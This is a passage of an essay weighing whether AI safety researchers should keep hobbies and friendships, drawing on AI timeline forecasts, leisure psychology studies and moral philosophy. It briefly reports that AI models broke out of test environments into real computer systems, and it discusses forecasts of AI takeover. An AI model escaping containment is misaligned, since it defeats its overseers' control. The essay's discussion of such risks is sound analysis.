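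Teaching is a much faster way to find recruits than waiting for a friend to take an interest. Someone who spends 40 hours teaching ten people about AI safety breaks even if each has about a one in 750 chance of joining the field as a result. *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* reports that the interviewees most involved in the field were enthusiastic about one such course, Cambridge's AI Safety Fundamentals. Many students on a course would have joined the field without it, while a friend who had never thought about AI probably wouldn't have. Even so, the course would have to be very ineffective to do worse per hour than waiting for a friend.

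### The Harry Potter story

Fan fiction was an awkward example for steven0461 to choose on LessWrong, because the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote a very long and popular piece of it. Yudkowsky was also one of the first people to work on AI risk. In his *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, published in instalments between 2010 and 2015, Harry grows up with a scientist stepfather and applies scientific reasoning to magic.

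The doctoral student who wrote *Interpersonal Approaches for X-Risk Education* came across the fan fiction by chance, then read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. These led to reading about misaligned AI. The student then thought the problem was serious, but saw it as the most important one only after finishing *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The fan fiction therefore deserves some of the credit for this reader's interest, though the book did much to convince the student, and a person with these interests might have found it anyway.

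A handful of such readers could have justified the time. The story runs to about 660,000 words, which would have taken Yudkowsky some 1,300 hours if he wrote 500 finished words an hour. Suppose each of his hours was worth ten of a typical recruit's, because he was one of very few people then working on the problem. To make up for that time, the story would have had to bring in five people who each added 3,000 hours of work. That seems quite likely, given how many readers of the right kind it had.

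Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a poor example of a hobby because he wrote it partly to teach the kind of reasoning that he thought would help people see the danger of AI. If he would have written the same story without that aim, it was a hobby with a very valuable side effect. But the title alone makes it more plausible that he would have written something else or nothing, which would make the story at least partly outreach.

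The example answers steven0461 in one respect, since an hour of writing fan fiction probably did more for AI safety than another hour of thinking about AI safety would have. But that was because of who the author was and what he put in the story. Someone who writes a romance between two minor characters for 200 readers has almost no chance of a similar effect. They may become a better writer, which would help if they later explain AI risk to the public, but practising explanations of AI risk would help more.

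### When the public is listening

In September 2026, far more people began talking about AI risk. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. His post reached 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026).

Several researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before Coxon did, Fortune (2026) notes, but this time two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of what he said. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so people could hardly accuse him of promoting its value. Lambert puts most weight on timing, arguing that by September AI's advances and incidents had made people more receptive to such warnings. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each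 announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

People outside the field will now listen to a safety researcher, but that is a weak reason to spend more time with them, because telling one more friend that AI might be dangerous adds little when most people already think so. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll survey from the end of September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 91% thought it important for the country to set guardrails.

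Some of this concern predates Coxon. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023. In the Quinnipiac poll, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives had hardly changed since March. Both questions were about daily life, so opinion about catastrophe may have changed more. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. A researcher with Republican friends is therefore more likely to know someone undecided.

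The surge in public attention matters most for contacts who can turn concern into a decision. If a legislator's assistant has to draft an AI bill this month, an hour with that assistant may be worth more than it was when nobody wanted a bill. The influence of a friend who repairs motorcycles is still one vote. Public attention therefore makes well-placed contacts more valuable relative to everyone else, which favours choosing contacts deliberately.

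Lambert says that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and suspects that he also asked advocacy groups to spread the post. Neither takes years of friendship, but earning a busy official's trust does, so a person who starts making friends only when the subject becomes urgent may be too late.

### Friendship compared with networking

Suppose a researcher wants to get to know an official who can get a proposal read. They could spend three hours a week at a motorcycle club for a year, about 150 hours in total, and get to know 20 people. If each has a 1% chance of being such an official or knowing one well, the researcher has an 18% chance of success. Or they could ask colleagues for introductions and spend ten hours on meetings, with perhaps a 50% chance of success. On these invented figures, asking colleagues is about 40 times as productive per hour.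 The club would need to have large other benefits to make up the difference.

Outreach has the same advantage over casual conversation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) announced another introductory course on AI safety in October, and anyone who wants to help the public understand the subject can teach or improve such a course. A friend who learns they were invited to dinner as a potential recruit may also stop coming.

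Friends have an advantage as messengers because people may be readier to believe a neighbour they have known for ten years, who has nothing to sell, than the leader of an AI company. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, although the pollsters didn't ask about neighbours. The advantage depends on the neighbour already being a friend, so nobody can gain it quickly by networking.

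Spending time with others helps people recover from work, but friends outside the field may also make it easier to be honest about a project in a way that colleagues can't. A researcher whose only friends work in AI safety could lose them by leaving the field or criticising an employer. A serious hobby may make honesty easier too. No study described here measures the effect.

The people who most need friends outside the field may find it hard to enjoy their company. Salamon wrote that those who could no longer relax in company had particular trouble with friends outside their circle. Outside friends have also offered less of an escape since September, when AI risk was, in Newton's words, "suddenly all anyone is talking about". Someone who has spent the day testing a model that misbehaves may now have to explain it again at dinner.

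These benefits don't require many evenings. A researcher who has lost touch with everyone outside the field could get much of the honesty and support by seeing one or two trusted old friends once or twice a month. A fifth evening a month with the same people would add little news and hardly any new criticism.

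## How much time is left for an investment to pay off

A good night's sleep helps someone the next morning. A friend in a government office may take a year or more to trust that person enough to explain which officials ignore long memos. Learning a new subject can take longer still. Someone might need 200 hours to learn enough Egyptology for it to be useful, which is almost four years at one hour a week. If advanced AI arrives before then and people can no longer affect how it turns out, the study will not have contributed any ideas to AI safety.

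A broad interest is an investment in that it takes an hour from direct work now and makes some extra work possible later. Rest probably makes up for the lost time within days, a friendship within months or years, and a new field of knowledge within years. These are rough guesses, but they differ enough that the same amount of remaining time can be long enough for one and much too short for another.

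### What an hour of learning returns

Suppose that an hour of learning adds *g* hours' worth of direct work every year for *T* years, where *T* is the horizon. (This *g* is different from the break-even gain in the weekly calculation.) Later work may be worth less than work done today, so we discount it at a yearly rate *r*. The hour then returns

*g*(1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*

hours of today's work, and it beats an hour of direct work if the result is more than 1.

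If *g* = 0.25, each hour of learning adds 15 minutes of work a year. At a discount rate of 5%, that hour returns 1.97 hours over ten years but only 0.48 over two, and it breaks even after about four and a half years. At a rate of 50%, it returns only 0.50 hours over ten years, and a longer horizon adds almost nothing.

The table turns the question round and gives the value of *g* that an hour of learning needs in order to break even.

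| Horizon | Discount rate of 5% | Discount rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.03 | 1.27 |
| 2 years | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| 5 years | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 10 years | 0.13 | 0.50 |

With two years left and a 5% annual discount rate, 100 hours spent on Egyptology would have to add the equivalent of 53 hours of safety research a year, or about an hour a week, starting immediately, to break even. Egyptology seems unlikely to add that much to the work of someone who studies the internals of AI models.

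The formula also favors the hobby in two ways. It assumes that the benefits begin immediately, but if the hobby takes two years to become useful, the break-even horizon at 5% rises from four and a half years to seven. It also leaves out what people learn from direct work. If an hour of direct work adds 0.1 hours a year to later work, the hobby's advantage shrinks to 0.15 hours a year, and the hobby takes about eight years to catch up.

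### What belongs in the discount rate

The discount rate measures how much less an hour of work does for AI safety next year than today. It shouldn't include the chance that advanced AI arrives in the meantime, because the horizon already accounts for it.

Buck Shlegeris argued for a steep discount rate because he expected many more people to want to work on the problem later. If the total amount of research grows by 25% a year, and the value of an hour falls in proportion, the rate is about 22%. At that rate, an hour of learning with *g* = 0.25 takes ten years to break even.

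But growth in the field may not belong in the rate. A commenter on an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord points out that someone who solves the easy problems early leaves fewer of them for everyone else, so the two effects should cancel out. If a newcomer would have solved an easy problem in 2028, solving it in 2026 frees the newcomer to try a harder one. The field then gains the answer to the harder problem, which is roughly what an extra hour in 2028 would have added. If both hours come before the deadline and their results simply add up, they are worth about the same.

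An early hour is worth more if it changes what other people do later. A researcher who shows in 2026 that a popular technique fails can save hundreds of newcomers from spending two years on it, while the same result in 2028 would save them much less time. This effect belongs in the discount rate, but it is large only for direct work that others build on.

AI could raise or lower the discount rate. Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up the labour of Anthropic's researchers perhaps tenfold to double the company's overall progress, because they also need computing power for experiments and each new improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. If safety researchers get a similar speedup, an hour spent directing AI systems next year could be worth far more than an hour today. The discount rate would then be negative, and people would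 have a good reason to reach that year rested and competent.

The same progress can also make a skill worthless. Someone who spent last winter learning to write fast code for AI chips may already find that a model does it better. A discount rate of 50%, at which a skill's value halves about every 17 months, no longer seems extreme for technical skills like this.

### Ord on the timing of work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord wrote that people are "nearsighted" about time, because threats to humanity's survival or long-term future are harder to prepare for the further away they are. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then discover that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. If they had waited, they could have chosen more useful work.

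He gave four reasons to do some work early:

- Changing course does more good the sooner it happens.
- Self-improvement, such as a degree or better time management, leaves more years in which to use the gains.
- Growth can multiply later work, and an early hour of building a movement might produce a hundred later ones.
- Some research has to go through many stages in order, like the floors of a skyscraper, although Ord was least certain how much this matters.

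Ord thought that specific research in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while an hour spent on growth or on choosing a better direction might be worth ten times as much. If research became ten times as valuable over 25 years, the discount rate would be about −9%, and our hour of learning would return 4.1 hours over ten years.

This is the best theoretical argument for investing in oneself, but it is a much weaker argument for hobbies. Ord counts only lasting gains that need little upkeep as self-improvement. His examples of general-purpose resources are money, political influence and people who support the cause. Like Salamon's general capacities, these stay useful when plans change, but people usually acquire them on purpose. Learning to manage one's time for a safety job is career capital, and recruiting supporters is direct work.

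Ord's advice also depended on his expectation that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, while the leading AI researchers among them said 2050. He therefore recommended more work on direction, self-improvement and growth "over the next decade", and more research on specific risks after that. That decade ended in 2024, so even on his original schedule, the balance should by now have shifted towards direct work.

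Another commenter doubted that people could separate the stages so neatly. Trying a concrete problem teaches researchers things they can't learn from planning, and a movement needs interesting research to attract researchers.

Ord has since shortened his own forecast but still defends slow projects. His *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if its aims were wrong. His 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred, and he puts the chance of such AI within five years at about one in five. A book that takes five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

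Toby Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, because he feared there wasn't time. He now thinks it was one of the best things he has done. After it came out, he thought it was too late to write another book, but later decided he had given that argument too much weight. He guesses that if someone's best option ignoring AI would take five to ten years to pay off, it is still their best option about half the time once they take AI into account.

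That 80% doesn't settle whether to write a book, because Ord adds that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later. This raises the value of direct work today, and in some cases it matters more than the risk of finishing too late. The slow projects he considers are books, doctorates, new organisations and new research fields. Most of these are attempts to reduce AI risk, and they can reach thousands of people, so their success is little evidence that an evening with the motorcycle would pay off.

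In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. He also warned against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The strongest new evidence for a short horizon came four months after that interview, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks investigating and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica reports that they are confident faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

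The size of the acceleration is less certain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other companies. METR notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so research on whether a future system is safe may not speed up as much.

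Even people who follow AI closely had expected less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not predicted a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Benjamin Todd, also quoted there, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures that AI might do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027.

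The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about AI timelines over about three months in 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

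Patel's main argument comes from mathematics, where AI systems have solved famous problems by working persistently and connecting ideas from different areas. He thinks the same abilities will help in AI research, because a company mostly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model and can test this directly. He also reports that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

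*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems can keep making AI research more efficient without much more computing power or data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this feedback loop is too weak to expect it soon. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

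The shortest forecast in the table comes from Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, as Patel summarises it in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Christiano | One in three chance within a year of AI that could overthrow the government, if nobody slows down |
| Kokotajlo | More than 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
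| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ord | About 20% chance of transformative AI within five years of March 2026, with a median of 2038 |
| Erdil | About 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation |

The horizon could fall before or after any of these dates. A researcher may lose the chance to influence AI before it can do every job, for example if AI systems take over the design of their successors first. People could also keep some influence for years after AI has overtaken them. Christiano's forecast assumes that nobody slows down, so successful work on slowing AI development would give other investments more time to pay off.

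### When the horizon is uncertain

Because the forecasts differ this much, a person has to average the return over different horizons. If two years and ten years are equally likely and the discount rate is 5%, an hour of learning with *g* = 0.25 returns 1.22 hours on average. Using the average horizon of six years would give 1.30, which is too high because each additional year adds less than the one before.

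We can apply Erdil's and Kokotajlo's figures to the same example by assuming a horizon of two years if AI overtakes human experts before 2029 and ten years otherwise. With Erdil's 20% chance of the short horizon, the hour returns 1.67 hours. With Kokotajlo's "more than 50%", it returns less than 1.22. The hour stops being worthwhile once the chance of the short horizon exceeds about 65%. If the horizon ends by the end of 2030, as Patel's forecast suggests, the hour returns at most 0.91 hours.

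This assumes that work is equally valuable whether the horizon turns out short or long. If work matters more in the short case, both the direct hour someone gives up and the later work they gain are worth more. But with only two years left, the later work doesn't make up for the lost hour, so the investment looks worse. The table shows what the hobby returns for each hour's worth of direct work given up.

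| Value of work in the short case compared with the long case | Even odds | 20% chance of the short case |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.22 | 1.67 |
| Twice as much | 0.97 | 1.47 |
| Four times as much | 0.77 | 1.22 |

At even odds, investing loses to direct work if work matters more than about 1.85 times as much in the short case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, examines whether it does by comparing the full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. If automation comes soon, fewer people will have worked on safety and the risk of an AI takeover is probably higher, so each person can do more. If it comes later, the field will have had time to grow and understand the problem better.

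Growth in the field matters a lot in this comparison, even if it doesn't belong in the discount rate. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year. If total safety research grows at 10%, there will be about twice as much after ten years as after two, and at 25% there will be six times as much. If the value of an hour falls in proportion to the total, an hour of work is worth between two and six times as much in the short case as in the long one.

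However, Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% better if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because the earlier date makes it more likely that a few people seize extreme power. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more in the longer case. This reduces the short case's advantage to about 1.5 times if research grows slowly and a little over four times if it grows fast. The investment is still worth making at even odds with slow growth, but clearly not with fast growth.

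Forethought concludes that direct work against AI takeover has the most leverage if the time left is near the short end of a two-to-ten-year range, particularly for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once. A first-year student can do much less if time is that short, so their plans should give more weight to longer timelines.

### Sprinting and Salamon's five years

One argument for a sprint is that people with fewer useful years left have less future work to protect, so they can accept a higher risk of burnout. For someone going from 50 hours a week to 60, the acceptable rise in the yearly chance of burning out for good is about five percentage points with two useful years left, compared with two points with five years left.

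Salamon accepted part of this. She thought 60-hour weeks would in many ways feel saner if everything depended on one engineering project, perhaps even on a five-year horizon. She would still have kept holidays and Sabbaths, because she expected people without them to work hard at "dumb subtasks".

But she didn't believe such a project existed. When a commenter, Shmi, asked whether people who drop everything for AI safety understand how uncertain the dates are, Salamon answered that the sacrifice would probably not help in most cases, even if AI came in five years. She thought they would do better to keep their hobbies, their long-term interests and their ability to make new sense of things. Shmi agreed that a sprint makes sense if people know they have ten years of work to finish in five. But Shmi thought people should pace themselves, as in a marathon of unknown length, when nobody knows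 how much work there is or whether the goal is achievable.

The five-year horizon in that exchange ends in July 2027, so little of it is left. At a 5% discount rate and with *g* = 0.25, an hour of learning in July 2022 would return about 1.1 hours by then, but an hour in July 2024 would return only 0.70. Only learning done in roughly the first six months would return at least as much time as it took. Someone who expects a five-year horizon should therefore invest at the beginning and then stop, whereas Salamon wanted people to keep their hobbies throughout.

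Her argument that nobody knows what will work can improve these figures. Suppose people have only a 40% chance of choosing a useful project now, but the chance soon rises to 80% as their understanding improves. Later work is then worth twice as much as work today, so the returns double. An hour of learning returns 2.2 hours over five years, well over the hour spent, but still only 0.95 hours over two years.

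Even this assumes that understanding improves almost immediately. If people are as confused in 2031 as they are now, waiting gains them nothing. Salamon's five-year claim is plausible for learning that helps someone recognise better work, but very doubtful for learning that only adds another skill. The claim also depends on having five years left, which she had more reason to expect in 2022 than anyone has at the end of 2026.

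### What still pays within two years

Rest is worthwhile even if only two years remain, because its benefits arrive within days. Someone who works seven days a week should take a day off whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2040. A sprint before a deadline can still make sense, but two years is far too long to go without enough sleep.

Looking for better work is also still worthwhile when only two years are left. A person who works 45 hours a week has about 4,700 working hours in that time. If they spend 100 of those hours looking, they need only about a 1% chance of finding and switching to a project three times as valuable to make up for the lost time. A review that makes someone abandon a harmful project can be worth the hours it took within the same week. Months of retraining would raise the required chance, so it makes sense to look first for projects they can already do.

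Existing friendships have an advantage over new ones because an old friend can tell someone within days that their plan sounds mistaken. If a new friendship takes a year to become useful, each hour spent on it has to produce more than an hour's worth of work in the second year. Recruitment also becomes harder to justify. A recruit who needs a year of training has one year left to contribute, perhaps 600 hours of work that nobody else would have done. An hour with friends therefore needs a one in 600 chance of producing a recruit, rather than one in 3,000.

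Someone who learns a new field almost never recovers the time spent learning it within two years, unless they need it for their current work. Someone who already knows Egyptology loses nothing by using it, but a beginner who studies it for an hour a week will have studied for about 100 hours after two years. An hour on the motorcycle is better spent if the motorcycle already runs and an evening with it helps the person sleep.

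It is harder to say how long an investment in motivation takes to pay off. A few years after Salamon put off having a child, most people around her still thought the decision had worked, and she noticed the damage only later. So someone with exactly two years left might be able to suppress a deep personal goal without their work suffering before then. But they can't know that they have exactly two years, and Salamon's own guess in 2009 about how much time was left turned out to be much too short.

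## When leisure is valued for its own sake

Someone who rebuilds a motorcycle in order to reduce AI risk may get less rest, company and inspiration from it than someone who just loves motorcycles. The calculation so far treats a hobby as a tool and assumes that both people benefit equally. If some of the benefits go only to people who aren't seeking them, a person who takes up a hobby because of its calculated value will get less out of it than the calculation predicts.

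### Plans that defeat themselves

Salamon thinks something like this happened to her. In the comments on her essay, she describes a "narrative addiction", a habit of choosing most of her actions by working backwards, or "backchaining", from one story about how they mattered. The habit made it harder for her to relax completely or to have friendships that served no further purpose.

Since a plan to stop backchaining is more backchaining, Salamon thought people needed some other trick, but did not say what it was.

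The Jewish Sabbath may be one. In the same thread, Raemon quoted Ben Hoffman's view that the Sabbath's rigid rules are useful partly because they cause trouble for people whose lives are too full. Jewish law lets people break the Sabbath when lives are at stake, and Hoffman thinks that anyone who breaks it every week should consider whether they are in a permanent state of emergency. Someone who keeps the Sabbath doesn't have to ask each Saturday whether the rest is worth it. Yitz keeps it and is agnostic, so it doesn't seem to require faith. But a person who believes that AI threatens everyone can say every week that lives are at stake, and could easily use the exception to work every Sabbath.

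### What the experiments measured

Researchers have tested milder versions of Salamon's worry by changing how people approach an enjoyable activity. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, Etkin (2016) had 105 students colour in simple shapes for ten minutes and showed some of them a running count of the shapes they had finished. Students who saw the count coloured more shapes on average (8.7, compared with 6.9 for the others), but they used fewer colours, and independent judges rated their drawings as less creative (2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.0). They also enjoyed the activity slightly less (4.6 compared with 5.1 on a seven-point scale), although that difference could be due to chance.

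In Etkin's other experiments, people walked or read. They did more while they could see a count, but once it was gone they did less than people who had never had one. Etkin argues that counting makes fun feel like work. Someone who logs their evenings of Egyptology to check that they are on course for 200 hours might therefore read more pages, think less inventively about them, and give up when they stop keeping the log.

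A fixed appointment can have a similar effect. Tonietto and Malkoc report 13 studies of scheduled leisure in *The Calendar Mindset*. In one, 68 students imagined getting frozen yogurt with a friend. Those who imagined arranging it two days ahead rated it 5.0 out of 9 for feeling like a chore or a commitment, compared with 3.4 for those who imagined bumping into the friend. An arrangement with a friend is a commitment, but the rating for "chore" alone was also higher, at 4.0 compared with 2.9, and the result held for activities people imagined doing alone. In another study, students enjoyed a real coffee break less if they had set an exact time for it than if they had planned it only roughly.

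People are also more likely to do what they have scheduled, Malkoc says in *How scheduling takes the fun out of free time* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2016). If appointments double the number of evenings someone spends with friends but make each one 10% less enjoyable, total enjoyment still rises by 80%. Rough plans, such as two free evenings and a Sunday with no set hours, avoid most of this trade-off.

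The belief that leisure is a waste of time comes closest to steven0461's challenge. In *Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment*, Tonietto, Malkoc and colleagues (2021) gave 458 students one of four invented newspaper articles and then showed them a funny cat video.

| Subject of the article | Average enjoyment of the video, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Leisure is wasteful | 55.1 |
| Leisure is unproductive | 53.9 |
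| Leisure is productive | 63.0 |
| Coffee makers | 63.8 |

The gaps of 8 to 10 points are about a quarter of a standard deviation, and some of them could be due to chance. But in another experiment with 351 students, an article that *praised* leisure for being wasteful also lowered enjoyment, from 67 to 59. In a survey, students who saw leisure as wasteful were more often depressed and anxious, but depression may itself make leisure seem pointless.

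People who work on AI risk are probably more prone than most to the belief that leisure is wasteful. When Tonietto and colleagues asked 153 students when leisure feels wasteful, 64% chose "when I should be working". Someone who thinks any hour of work might help prevent extinction can feel they should be working at any time of day.

Most of these results show that people enjoyed their leisure less, not that they benefited less from it. The exceptions are the duller drawings and the tendency to stop once the counter has gone, since a hobby can't help someone who has dropped it. None of the experiments tested whether people worked better the next day, had better ideas a month later or kept their friends. If recovery falls by the same proportion as enjoyment did between the students who read about coffee makers and those who read that leisure is wasteful, a hobby that would have made someone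 2.5% more productive makes them only 2.2% more productive. For a person with a 45-hour week, that reduction is just enough to turn a gain into a loss. A hobby with a larger benefit would still easily produce a net gain.

The table also counts against the strongest form of Salamon's worry. Students who had just read that leisure reduces stress and increases energy enjoyed the video as much as those who had read about coffee makers, so knowing that leisure is useful didn't spoil their enjoyment. In Ohio State University's *Think leisure is a waste?*, Malkoc even advises people who find leisure wasteful to "make fun activities part of a larger goal".

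That is nearly the opposite of what Salamon recommends, and other evidence supports her. Etkin describes an experiment by Fishbach and Choi in which people who thought about what they would achieve from yoga became less interested in doing it. In another, preschoolers who heard that carrots would help them count found the carrots less tasty and ate fewer. The difference may be that the yoga and the carrots each came with a specific goal, while the article about leisure made a general point that readers could forget once the cats appeared. If so, a researcher can know that hobbies help people work and still enjoy them, but would enjoy them less when sitting down at the workbench specifically to have an idea about AI.

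### A standard for a life and a rule for an hour

If thinking about the benefits does spoil them, that is a reason not to do the calculation in the garage, but the calculation could still be correct. Philosophers have worked out this distinction in detail because a similar problem affects consequentialism, the view that the right act is the available one with the best consequences.

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) imagines a devoted husband called John. When a friend admires how well he cares for his wife, Anne, John answers that people should help when they are especially well placed to, and that he knows her needs better than anyone. He adds that he has great affection for her, so it is no burden. His answer is kind, but it might hurt Anne, because she seems to matter to him mainly as an opportunity to do good.

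Railton's solution starts with a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A professional tells him to care more about the game itself and think less about the result. He works at this, comes to love the game, and wins more. He no longer thinks about winning while he plays, but he hasn't deceived himself, since he knows why he made the change and would have dropped it if his play had got worse.

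Railton then distinguishes two views that people often confuse. Under *subjective* consequentialism, people facing a choice should always work out which act would do the most good and then try to do it. *Objective* consequentialism is only a standard for judging acts, by which an act is right if it would in fact do the most good of those available, however the person chose it. Someone can accept this standard and reject the subjective rule. Railton calls this person a sophisticated consequentialist, who wants to lead the life that does the most good and uses whatever ways of thinking achieve that. He defines the standard by actual results, but notes that nearly the same argument works with expected value.

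Constantly calculating the expected value of one's time probably lowers that value. A tightrope walker who reflects on the value of concentrating loses concentration. Someone who has to decide how long to deliberate must first decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end, unless they act from habit at some point. A researcher can likewise use the break-even test once a year to judge whether they do more for AI safety with motorcycles in their life than without, and not think about AI while working on one.

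Railton accepts that good habits will sometimes lead to the wrong act. His example is Juan, who lives apart from his wife, Linda, and normally sees her every other week. One week she seems low, so he makes an extra trip, although he knows the fare would do more good helping to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. By the objective standard, the trip is wrong. But to be someone who would send the money instead, Juan would have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might become more cynical and self-centred and do less good over his life. He may therefore have the best character available to him even though it sometimes leads him to do the wrong thing.

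The same could be true of a researcher who goes for a ride on the evening before a deadline. This defence works only if the character leads to more good overall, which is the kind of factual claim steven0461 was asking about. The distinction between a standard and a rule therefore shows that nobody has to think about AI risk while repairing a motorcycle, but not that the repair is the better use of the hour.

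### Whether such a hobby can be sincere

Railton's sophisticated consequentialist meets what he calls a counterfactual condition. Juan visits Linda because he loves her, but he would try to live differently if he came to think that his way of life was morally indefensible. One might doubt that this is love. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton misidentifies the problem, which lies in the conditions that govern whether a friendship continues as well as in what a person has in mind during it. Someone who would drop you as soon as the greater good required it may not be much of a friend, even if he never thinks about the greater good when you are together.

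Railton's paper contains part of an answer. A person can care about something for its own sake without caring about it above everything else. Otherwise nobody could be committed to both a spouse and a child, since in a conflict one of them has to come first. Most friendships also have limits, and would end if one friend turned out to be cruel. Whether such a limit spoils the friendship depends on how easily it is reached. Linda has little to fear if Juan would leave her only after becoming convinced that their life together was indefensible, but she would be right to worry if he reviewed the marriage every month against the cost of wells.

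Being willing to give up a hobby is easier than being willing to give up a marriage, because a hobby has no feelings to hurt. Someone who loves old engines, but would sell them if they were ruining important work, still loves them in the ordinary way. Many people with demanding jobs think of their hobbies in roughly this way.

A person who has no hobby and wants one for the sake of AI safety is in a harder position than the tennis player, who already played and could tell from the score whether his new attitude was working. Someone who takes up Egyptology to become a better researcher has no such measure, because an effect of one or two per cent would justify an hour a week but is far too small to notice. They can't tell whether they meet the counterfactual condition or have started to enjoy Egyptology and stopped checking. They would do better to go back to something they once loved, since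 they at least know they can enjoy it without a reason.

Someone can also keep the calculating motive and still care about particular things. *The Alienation Objection*, from an online introduction to utilitarianism, calls this the "subsumption strategy". Someone who wants everyone's life to go well thereby wants Linda's life to go well, and doesn't have to see her as a means to anything. They can also treat their own pleasure in motorcycles as one small part of the good they want in the world. This makes the motive more attractive but doesn't justify much leisure, because an impartial person would count an hour of their own pleasure the same as an hour of anyone else's.

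### Whether the calculation asks the wrong question

In *Moral Saints* (1982), the philosopher Susan Wolf rejects the demand that a life should be as morally good as possible. She defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as it can be. A person who spends every free hour feeding the hungry has no time to read novels, play the oboe or improve their tennis. None of these activities is essential on its own, but Wolf thinks that a life without any of them is strangely barren, and that we have good reason not to want it for ourselves or for people we love. She finds it odd to value such things only for what they add to general happiness. She concludes that morality is one point of view from which to judge a life, and that a person can be wonderful without being as moral as possible.

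On this view, steven0461 asks the hobbyist for the wrong kind of justification, because an hour of Egyptology can be worthwhile for its own sake even if it does less for AI safety than an hour of direct work.

The obvious reply is that Wolf's view may be right in normal times, but if advanced AI could kill everyone, personal projects should give way until the danger has passed. Railton's theory gives this reply some support. He thinks that how much morality disrupts people's lives should depend on how bad the state of the world is.

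The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's "agent-centred prerogative" allows people to give their own projects extra weight rather than always doing the most good. In one version, people may count their own interests some fixed number of times more than a stranger's. On the earlier rough estimate, the average hour of direct work saves two lives. If each of those people would live another 40 years, that is about 700,000 hours of life. To justify spending the hour on a motorcycle ride instead, someone would have to count their own hour about 700,000 times as much as a stranger's. If direct work does only a hundredth as much good, the ratio is still about 7,000.

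No reasonable prerogative seems to stretch that far. But well-off people have lived with similar ratios for decades without AI. If $4,000 given to a good charity saves a life with 40 years left, the $40 someone spends on a four-hour evening out could have bought about 3,500 hours of a stranger's life. They are valuing each of their own hours nearly 900 times as much as a stranger's. Wolf wrote with world hunger in mind, so her argument already took very high stakes into account. Anyone who says such stakes override personal projects should accept that they did so long before AI, but few people who make this reply about AI seem to believe that.

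High stakes also don't show that the situation needs one more hour from one more person. Besides the state of the world, Railton mentions how other people act, what institutions exist and how much the individual can do. When there is no organised relief after a disaster, people all over the country may have to drop everything and help. Once there is a proper relief service, amateurs who rush to the scene mostly get in its way. AI safety today lies between these cases. It has organisations and thousands of workers, so a junior researcher's extra evening matters less than it would have in 2008, but the problem is still not well covered. The high stakes are a strong reason to give AI risk a large part of one's working life, but a weaker reason to give it the last free evening of the week as well.

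### Bensinger's objection

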